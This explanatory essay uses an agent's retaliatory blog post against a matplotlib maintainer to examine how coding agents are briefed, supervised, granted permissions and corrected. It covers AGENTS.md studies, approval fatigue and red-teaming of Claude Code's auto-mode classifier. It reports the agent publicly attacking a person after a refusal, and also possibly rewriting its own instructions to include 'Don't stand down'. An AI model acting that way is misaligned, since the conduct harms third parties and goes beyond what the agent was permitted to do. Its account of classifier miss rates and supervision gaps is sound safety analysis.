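The operator also published the agent's instruction file. Following its instructions to read the documentation and check the context would have prevented the first mistake. The file also contained the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to be intimidated by people or other AI systems, which may have encouraged the second. It didn't specifically cover how open-source projects treat newcomers. Its only firm rules were not to be unpleasant (in cruder words) and not to leak private information.

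Shambaugh finds it easy to see how such a file could lead to the attack. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested how the same agent would respond to the same refusal with a different file. The operator also switched between models from several companies, and some models may be more likely to retaliate than others.

### Testing instruction files

Many projects now brief coding agents with a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It usually contains an overview of the code and instructions on how to run tests, which tools to use and what style to follow. The agent's software puts the file into the model's context at the start of each session, so the agent does not have to look for it.

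In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent tried each task once with no file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file written by a language model. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests. The researchers also tried model-written files on 300 tasks from better-known projects that had no developer-written file.

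Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 13 more successes in 552 attempts. Model-written files lowered it by about 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on the better-known projects. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The paper gives that gap as 7%, which may be a relative difference, since the two averages are about 4.4 points apart.

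The files did make the agents more expensive to run:

| Average cost per task, little-known projects | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Gloaguen and colleagues say that developers' files raised the cost by at most 19%, but these figures imply that 19% was the average and that GPT-5.2's cost rose by 42%, though the estimates for GPT-5.2 are imprecise. Part of the extra cost came from following the files' instructions, since agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

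Newer models may not do much better with such files. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran 288 attempts at up to 17 tasks from three projects. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53% of attempts without a file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 59% without a file and 57% with one. The study would probably have missed a moderate benefit, since Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. In the narrowly failed attempts that Khatri examined, the agents had made design or logic mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

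### What the success rate leaves out

The tests behind these results check only whether the code works, so the results don't show that briefing an agent is a waste of money. Code can pass a project's tests and still break its customs, as MJ Rathbun's change to matplotlib did.

Whether agents do what the file says matters more for norms, and they mostly did. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the file's effect, because projects that mention uv are also the ones set up for it. Still, agents used project-specific tools more often with a file than when the researchers had removed it.

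A more direct example in Khatri's results is the project opshin, whose file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and its attempts took about 23% less time with the file. The agent had to learn from the file that people on this project avoid running all the tests. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks and the difference was not statistically significant, but it is the kind of change we would expect from a useful briefing.

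Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. Overviews of the code did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. A short list of local norms would also cost less.

A project can also repeat a norm just before newcomers need to follow it, as an arrow painted at a junction does for drivers. Matplotlib's current pull request form includes a question about whether contributors used AI and a link to the policy. However, an agent that submits its code from a command line may never see the form.

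### Approving each action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In early 2026 Anthropic studied how they used this control. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. After about 750 sessions, they did so over 40% of the time, and the rate at which they interrupted the agent had risen from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

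These trends are compatible. A user who approves every command has little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing the next one. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in. Users may therefore be moving from one form of supervision to another. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong, and people who disliked supervising it may have stopped using it. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study's text in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some users may simply have been changing a default setting they didn't like.

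*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. This figure is also hard to interpret, because approving 97% would be right if 97% of the commands were safe.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

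The testers may have been less careful than a programmer working on a real project, because they had less at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the 89% would be more informative alongside the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocks. But the gap is very large, and the decline within a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

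Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. These are shares of flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in one group, that group's percentage would fall without its users being any safer.

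### Whether a supervisor sees the breach

MJ Rathbun published its attack article with "git push", the command programmers use to upload their work. An operator approving one command at a time would have seen the same command for a harmless post, and only the title would have hinted at the difference. The operator would have had to read the article to catch the breach.

Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from putting a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. The classifier can therefore enforce some norms that the user hasn't stated, such as keeping internal reports internal, which most employees would know to do without being told. It might not have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, because the operator had told the agent to blog often and respond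 as it liked.

People seem to supervise more actively when they can see what an agent intends. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of requests for permission. Some users may have rejected plans only because they wanted a different design. Still, a plan that included "publish an article about the maintainer who refused my code" would have been easier to judge than the command that published the article.

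### Widening an agent's permissions

Good first issues give human newcomers graduated exposure to a project. They are small and not urgent, and maintainers help beginners through them. Matplotlib also asks newcomers to wait until it has merged or closed their first pull request before they open another. Shambaugh thought the effort of helping beginners was wasted on "ephemeral" agents, which would not stay to become experienced contributors.

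An operator can also create stages for an agent by first having it do the same work as people, then comparing the results but using only the people's. The operator can next let the agent propose changes that a person must accept, and later make some changes alone.

A pull request already limits permissions in this way, since anyone can propose code but only maintainers can add it. This limit kept MJ Rathbun's code out of matplotlib. The operator also ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. But nothing limited what the agent could publish about other people.

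Claude Code's auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most requests for approval, is a documented example of widening in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who uses auto mode |
|---|---|
| Before 14 August | Users who choose it |
| From 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or administrator has set another default |
| The following month, as planned in August | Business customers and those using Claude through cloud providers |
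| From late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

For the August change, Anthropic required auto mode to be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and it says auto mode met this standard on every measure it tested. But the standard is low, given that the testers missed six in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic also hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the classifier with invented examples of harmful behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not say in the announcement what miss rate would have delayed the change.

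Claude Code also goes back a stage and asks the user again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These stages reflect Anthropic's growing confidence in auto mode, but an agent does not repeat them at each new company. An agent new to a firm can have the same permissions in its first session as in its hundredth, although it knows least about the firm's customs in the first. This resembles letting a visitor drive on a foreign licence.

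Users can set their own stages for expanding Claude Code's permissions, but many skip the middle ones. About half of active command-line users have saved rules that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules allow any Python program. These rules permit more than they appear to, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

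Anthropic's study of autonomy suggests that users give models less freedom than the models could handle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. An agent's technical ability is a poor guide to how much freedom it should have in a new community. MJ Rathbun's ability to research a stranger, write an article and publish it within hours increased the harm it did.

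### Whether a correction lasts

An employee who has been corrected once will usually remember it the next day, but a language model doesn't change when a user corrects it. The correction stays in the text of the current session, and the next session starts without it unless another part of the system has saved it.

OpenClaw saves what an agent learns in text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that write these notes themselves and reread a file describing their identity at the start of every session. The instruction file for one agent, MJ Rathbun, included the line "These files are your memory" and an instruction to update them.

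For a correction to last, the agent has to save it, the saved version has to be right, the software has to load it when it is relevant, and the model has to follow it even if other instructions conflict with it. The matplotlib incident shows how the second and fourth conditions can fail. After the refusal, the agent first concluded that it should fight back and later that it should ask for clarification. Saving only the first lesson would have made its next dispute worse. If the agent had saved the second, the model might still not have followed it, because the agent's instructions also included "Don't stand down." Both lessons appeared on the agent's blog, but it is unclear whether either was saved to its memory files.

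The operator's correction was too vague to help much. After the criticism, the operator told the agent, "You should act more professional", which did not cover good first issues or attacks on people.

Another risk is that an agent that can rewrite its own instructions might save one bad inference and then treat it as an instruction in every later session. The operator could not say which model had added or changed some lines in the instruction file, including "Don't stand down". OpenClaw's default file includes an instruction to tell the user about such changes, but this is little protection if the user ignores the messages.

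Little direct evidence shows whether saved corrections work. The model-written files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested are a partial guide, since they are also notes for later sessions. They raised costs by 20–23% without improving results, even when a stronger model wrote them. But the models wrote them after reading the code, and a note about a specific mistake may be more useful. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that methods for learning from earlier tasks could produce better files, but did not test any. In Wynn and colleagues' debate experiment, a memory of recent refusals did little to help newcomers follow the hidden norm.

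In a simple experiment, researchers would correct an agent once, start a new session, and give it a task in which the same norm applies. Some agents would keep their own note of the correction, others would get a note written by a person, and the rest would have no note. The researchers should also include a similar-looking project that welcomes agents, to check whether the agents have wrongly learned to avoid all open-source projects.

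A user can also make a correction by adding a rule to Claude Code's settings. The classifier will then apply the rule in later sessions, even if the agent's notes don't include the correction or the reason for it. This works better for norms about identifiable actions, such as never uploading code to a public site, than for norms about how to treat people.

A project can also save the correction itself. Matplotlib now tells every newcomer in its guide that good first issues are for people. A note in MJ Rathbun's memory would have reached only that agent, but any agent that reads the guide can learn the rule, even if it has a different operator and has never had a pull request refused.
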